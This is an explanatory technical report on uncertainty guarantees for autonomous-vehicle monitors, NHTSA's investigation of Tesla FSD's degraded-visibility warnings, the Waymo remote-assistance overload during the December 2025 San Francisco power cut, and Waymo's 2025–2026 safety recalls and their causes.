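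The assumption of a gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is plausible for an elephant on a motorway, but much less so for fog. Light haze, which the training data contains, thickens gradually into fog in which the detector fails. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect guide to danger. A lorry painted in an unusual pattern may be harmless, while a dark, wet road is dangerous even if the network has trained on many.

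### A guarantee that depends on familiar conditions

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, attaches a guaranteed margin of error to the output of any model. Suppose the model forecasts where the car ahead will be in one second:

1. Collect 999 past forecasts that played no part in training, and measure how far each one was from the car's true position.
2. Sort the errors and take the 990th smallest, say 1.8 m.
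3. Draw a circle of that radius around each new forecast.

The circle contains the car's true position with at least 99% probability. The proof requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 990 smallest 99% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the circle is then larger.

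The same method can set a detector's threshold. If an alarm sounds whenever a forecast misses by more than 1.8 m, at most 1% of forecasts in normal conditions will cause a false alarm. The guarantee does not limit how many real hazards the detector misses.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If one forecast in 20 is made in fog, coverage could be 100% in clear air and 80% in fog, and overall coverage would still be 99%. When a car enters fog thicker than any in the 999 cases, its errors are no longer exchangeable with the errors in those cases, so the guarantee doesn't hold in conditions where it is needed.

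In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore conformal prediction's coverage guarantee under covariate shift by giving more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions. Engineers must know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and the method cannot help with a kind of input that the past cases lack.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that adapts during use. Let α be the intended miss rate, α_t the rate used to set the circle at step t, and m_t equal 1 if the circle missed and 0 if it did not. The update is

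α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − m_t),

where γ is a small step size. After a miss, α_t falls and the next circle is larger. Once α_t reaches zero the circle includes every position, so another miss is impossible and α_t rises again. Because α_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and each miss pushes it down by a fixed amount, the total number of misses cannot stray far from αT over T steps. With α = 0.01, γ = 0.005 and a starting value of 0.01, the miss rate over an hour at ten forecasts a second is between 0.45% and 1.55%, whatever the weather does.

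This guarantee holds without exchangeability, but it applies only to the long-run average. In the example, two misses in a row make the next circle infinite, so it is certain to contain the true position but is useless to a planner. If the stored errors all come from clear air, the method can alternate in fog between infinite circles and new misses. It also needs prompt feedback on its predictions. A car can check its forecast of another car's position a second later, but it gets no such feedback about an object it never detected.

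### One real event among 3,600 false alarms

Suppose a car's monitor checks its inputs once a second and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. In 1,000 hours, it makes 3.6 million checks and raises 3,600 false alarms. If the car also meets one unfamiliar hazard and the monitor catches it, only one of the 3,601 alarms is real. A car that stopped for every alarm would stop about every 17 minutes.

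For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in 3.6 million checks. To guarantee that rate, conformal prediction would need about 3.6 million calibration examples that are exchangeable with the conditions on the road. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real hazards.

Engineers can also require an alarm to persist for three checks in a row. If the errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in a billion checks. But a reflection that causes a false alarm in one second is usually still there in the next, so the real improvement is much smaller. A vehicle moving at 25 m/s also travels another 50 m while waiting for the two extra checks. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was a similar compromise.

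A high rate of false alarms matters less if the response is mild. With one real alarm in 3,601, responding is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 3,601 times as much harm when the alarm is real as it causes when the alarm is false. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds may meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not, since the car behind could hit the stopped one. A graded response also gives the monitor time to collect more evidence. The response must still be the right one, and in the robotaxi recall over flooded roads, the vehicles detected the hazard but responded wrongly.

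When the system responds by alerting a person, false alarms cause another problem, because people learn to ignore a warning that is nearly always wrong. Designers can make the warning quieter or less frequent, but then the driver may overlook it when it is correct.

### Tesla's missing and late warnings

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating such a warning system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, since October 2024. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The investigation began after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

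When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. In March 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its inquiry into that software to an engineering analysis, which examines a suspected defect in more depth. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

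A late warning can be almost as bad as none. In the running example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s toward an object 60 m ahead. If the warning comes at that point and the driver takes two seconds to look up and brake, the car travels 50 m before it starts to slow and hits the object at about 78 km/h. To stop in time, the driver would need the warning at 89 m, when the object is still too far away for the cameras to make out in fog. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, because waiting until it stops detecting a vehicle ahead would be too late.

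Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions, and is also examining six later incidents.

The nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because published documents do not show how often the software warned the driver in time when there was glare, fog or dust. The regulator also believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

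NHTSA has since demanded the missing numbers, among other data. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks for the detection software's alarm thresholds and its counts of correct, false and missed detections. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. The letter includes a question about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The reason for that change is not public, but a designer might choose a less noticeable alert if drivers found false alarms annoying.

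Tesla's public statements have been more confident than its warning system seems to justify. The letter quotes a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". According to NHTSA, Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If the technique uses raw sensor readings, it could preserve detail that normal image processing discards, but it could not recover detail from pixels saturated by glare or light blocked by dust.

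Tesla did not immediately comment when the inquiry was upgraded, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports Tesla's general position that FSD requires a fully attentive driver. That fairly describes the driver's duty, but the regulator's letter suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

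Much of Tesla's technical answer may stay private. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) lists one earlier reply as entirely confidential. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests in the July letter, including the one about false detections. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis, and news reports up to early December mention neither a recall nor the investigation's end.

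### Asking a person who is somewhere else

A robotaxi has no driver to hand control to, so it asks remote staff for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car sends a specific question, a person answers it, and the driving software can accept or reject the answer. The staff do not watch or steer the cars. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

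The median one-way delay between a car and a remote advice centre is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 7.5 to 12.5 m. The person also needs time to understand the scene, so remote advice suits a car that has stopped or can wait, but not one about to hit something.

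The person helping the car remotely can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American developers, describes a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't easily judge whether any of them has enough staff.

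If the connection fails or becomes too slow, several companies' cars are designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over to the side of the road. But the term is loosely defined, and a company might apply it to a car that simply stops in a traffic lane. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts. Smith would arguably assign a lower level of automation to a car that waits in the lane for help when a human driver would not.

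### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

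Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing to California's transport regulator. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it manually. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.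 SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

An example with invented numbers shows how a power cut can overwhelm a remote centre that normally has agents to spare. Suppose 800 cars share 40 agents and each request takes an agent one minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help after every two hours of driving, so about seven agents are busy at a time, and rarely more than 15. In a power cut, each car reaches a junction where it needs help after every five minutes of driving. The agents can answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets one answer every 20 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, 14 waiting and one being served, which means about 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

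The staffing plan in this example fails because it treats the cars' requests as independent. One broken signal adds a few requests, spread out among those from the rest of the fleet, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars send requests at once. Better detection in each car would not have helped if it produced more requests. Smith suggests that such a delay can get worse if a company sorts and assigns its requests badly, or if stationary robotaxis block one another and staff have to free them in the right order.

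Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the trouble to the scale of the blackout combined with the system's cautious approach to dark traffic signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a city hearing in March 2026. That caution made sense for each car, but it left vehicles standing in junctions when emergency crews needed to pass.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Other cars got in the way of firefighters at the substation and at a second fire, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges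 that its records were not designed to measure this and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but it believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension ended new trips, but each car already on the street still needed a route through the same dark junctions to a parking place or depot. A stop is a minimal risk condition only if the place is safe and the car does not obstruct anyone who urgently needs to pass. A car can often find such a place when it is the only one looking, but it may not when hundreds are looking at the same time.

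Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and can mark a region as having a power cut so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations. Both changes address the shared cause of these requests, which a monitor on a single car could not easily detect. But marking a region works only if the message reaches the cars. Smith points out that if a power cut also took down the wireless networks, no car could receive help. All the robotaxis in the area would then have to cross dark junctions unaided or find somewhere to stop.

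## What the robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 show

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and describe a remedy. Six of Waymo's reports from May 2025 to November 2026 describe situations that its cars handled wrongly. The system was mature by then, having passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, according to NHTSA (2025). Waymo owns the recalled cars and doesn't send them to a workshop. It usually updates their software or tightens the limits on where and when they drive. The reports typically list 100% of the vehicles as having the defect, which means that every car ran the affected software, not that every car misbehaved.

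### Chains and gates

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns Waymo vehicles' collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None injured anyone. Waymo attributes them either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded once it had detected it.

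A chain is hard to detect because it is thin. A chain 1 cm thick and 30 m away spans about 0.02° of a sensor's view. If a lidar's rows of beams were 0.2° apart, to take an illustrative figure, the gaps between rows would be about 10 cm at that distance, and most beams would pass above or below the chain. A gate is much easier to detect, so with gates the car's response may have been the bigger problem.

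Waymo rolled out the remedy, a software release, to its whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024, months before it decided on a recall. Waymo states that the release significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions, but gives no rates. The report, filed in May 2025, lists no collision after the rollout, so the remedy seems to have worked for at least four months.

### School buses and a change in prediction

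Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The older release had handled these encounters correctly, so the new errors were negative flips on public roads. A test of the priority-vehicle features alone might have missed the problem, because the change was in the predictions they relied on.

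Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations but no collisions to the fault.

The August release does not explain every violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May, so at least one probably came before the release. Violations continued after the update. By 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing it, the company had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and said the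 company refused.

A later case in Austin had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote staff a question asking if this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

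In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. It found that most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025, so the update did not stop the cars from passing school buses. This does not mean that violations became more frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before then, while the period afterwards was much longer and the fleet was growing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer school holidays.

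### Driving into water the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but drove on. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo does not explain why the software kept driving. Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle, and stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. Cameras and lidar measure the surface of muddy water, not its depth. A planner therefore has to weigh the known risk of stopping against an uncertain danger ahead.

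The interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) instead of changing this response. On the day of the event, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These limits work only where Waymo can predict flooding. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the limits were not enough. NHTSA (2026) had meanwhile sent a letter asking for an amended report describing the final remedy.

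### A stop signal the software did not keep in memory

On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped at the line, but cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describe the crash, based on Waymo's recall report 26E087. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo found that its software did not fully retain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. The company has identified no other collision with this cause.

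A planner can avoid this mistake if it stores the order and assumes it still applies until there is evidence that it has ended. Suppose officers hold traffic for 60 seconds on average, and the order is equally likely to end at any moment. Five seconds after the officer goes out of view, the probability that the order still applies is e^(−5/60), or 92%. A planner that uses only the current sensor readings detects no officer and a clear junction, which normally means that it may go. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness when it discarded an object's earlier positions.

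Waymo installed the remedy between mid-September and 6 November, before it filed the recall on 19 November. It is too early to judge whether the remedy has worked, and it may not cover similar situations. On 20 November, an officer in Phoenix strung police tape in front of a stopped Waymo car. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* includes Waymo's account that the tape came loose and fell, and that the car inched forward until the officer signalled it to stop. The broadcaster itself says the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the junction. If Waymo's account is right, the software again treated the loss of a visible signal as permission to go.

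### Closed freeway lanes, before and after a fix

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and the same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve its cars' awareness of closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. One passenger told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance.

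Waymo stopped freeway rides and, in June, recalled 3,871 vehicles. None of the 13 entries into work zones caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These causes can be hard to separate. Many planners add up penalties for each possible path and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying behind slow traffic carries a penalty of 5 for the risk of a rear-end collision, while driving in a closed lane carries a penalty of 20. If the software estimates a 20% probability that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering it is 4, so the car enters. Raising either the probability to 30% or the penalty to 30 would increase the expected penalty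 to 6, and the car would stay out. But raising either number also makes the car more likely to brake for a few stray cones on an open freeway.

The June update changed the cars' recognition and priorities, and made them slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June, starting in Phoenix. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counts the closures as the third problem that Waymo failed to solve with a quick fix. The entries of 18 May came after the April measures.

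Incidents in the autumn supported the criticism. According to Tiền Phong, eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November after failing to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. These apparently include three cars that drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November.

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while workers remove debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned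 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo tightened its operating limits that day, but on 9 November three more cars entered a construction area marked with cones. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets the same day but continued testing there with people behind the wheel. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

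On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. The company said it was still working on the remedy and that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). By 30 November, the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways, according to Rivers.

There is little sign in these counts that the June update helped. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because the fleet had grown and freeway service had expanded to Austin, but the published accounts don't include freeway mileage.

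Eighteen of the 24 entries come from four days. Cars that share software and maps are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so one confusing set of cones can affect several cars before the company reacts. The 24 entries are therefore less informative than 24 independent events would be.

### Four kinds of cause

The software may fail to recognise a situation, or recognise it but give something else priority. It may also lose information it had a moment earlier, or handle a situation correctly until an update changes its behaviour. A single fault can combine several of these causes.

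| Recall and situation | Kind of cause | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-034: chains and gates | Not recognised, or wrong response | Software update | No further collisions listed by May 2025 |
| 25E084: school buses | Broken by an update, which led the software to put clearing the way above waiting | Software update | Violations continued, some with other causes |
| 26E026: flooded roads | Recognised, but driving on took priority over stopping | Narrower ODD | Cars entered flooded streets in May 2026 |
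| 26E035: freeway closures, spring | Not recognised, or ranked below other hazards | Software update and better closure information | 11 more entries in autumn |
| 26E087: officer hidden from view | Not remembered | Software update | Too early to judge |
| 26E086: freeway closures, autumn | Mainly not recognised | Keep cars off freeways | No final remedy by 30 November 2026 |

Better perception could help with chains and some of the freeway closures. It would not have fixed the faults with the flooded road, the school buses or the officer's signal, because the cars had already detected the water, stopped or slowed for the buses and obeyed the officer. An out-of-distribution detector might not have helped with the buses, since a stopped school bus is a familiar sight. These faults were errors in the environment model, because the software acted as if a slow car could get through the water,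 the driver of a stopped bus wanted to move off, or an order had lapsed once the officer was out of view.

Each kind of cause also needs a different test. A single image can show whether the software recognises a cone, but testing its memory takes a scenario in which the officer disappears from view for several seconds. To find faults introduced by an update, engineers must rerun scenarios that the previous version passed. To test the software's priorities, they need scenarios with at least two competing hazards. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 50 kinds of hazard make 1,225 possible pairs.

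### How much the filings can show

Waymo wrote these explanations itself. It left the cause field unanswered in its reports on gates, school buses, floods and the spring freeway closures, so the causes in the table come from its descriptions of the defects. The "and/or" in the description of the seven Bay Area entries leaves unclear how many cars failed to recognise the closure and how many gave priority to another hazard. The filings also omit other problems, such as the cars that stood at dark junctions during the San Francisco power cut.

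The recalls are better evidence of wrong behaviour than of harm. The freeway and school bus recalls involved no collisions, and they are compatible with Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But 24 freeway entries are too few to establish safety. Even if the entries were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as about one in eight at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. More recalls do not necessarily mean worse driving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

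Public data make it hard to compare Waymo with other companies. Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo's large share probably reflects the size of its fleet, but the count does not include the miles each company drove. A rival with fewer recalls might drive more safely, drive much less or report fewer of its mistakes. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times, but an investigation does not provide a failure rate.

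Comparable figures for human drivers are also scarce. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses, but the company left those rates out of its report. The NTSB recorded the five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin only because it was investigating the Waymo car.
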